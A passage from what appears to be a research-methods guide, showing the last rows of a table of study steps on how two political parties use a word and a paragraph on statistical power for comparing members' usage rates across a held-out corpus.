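| 6 | Has readers who can't see the party labels judge how the locked-away speeches use each word | About what the two sides mean by it |
| 7 | Repeats steps 5 and 6 for years when the other side governed | About the parties' language beyond their role in government |
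| 8 | Changes the wording and measures readers' responses | About the word's effect on readers |

In step 5, the unit of analysis is the member, so the researcher calculates each member's rate of use and compares the rates between the two groups. With about 38 members in each group and one word on the list, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.64 standard deviations. If the list contains 20 words and the researcher divides the 5% error rate among them, the difference must be about 0.89 standard deviations for the same 80% chance. With a corpus of this size, the researcher should therefore test only a handful of words on the held-out half.
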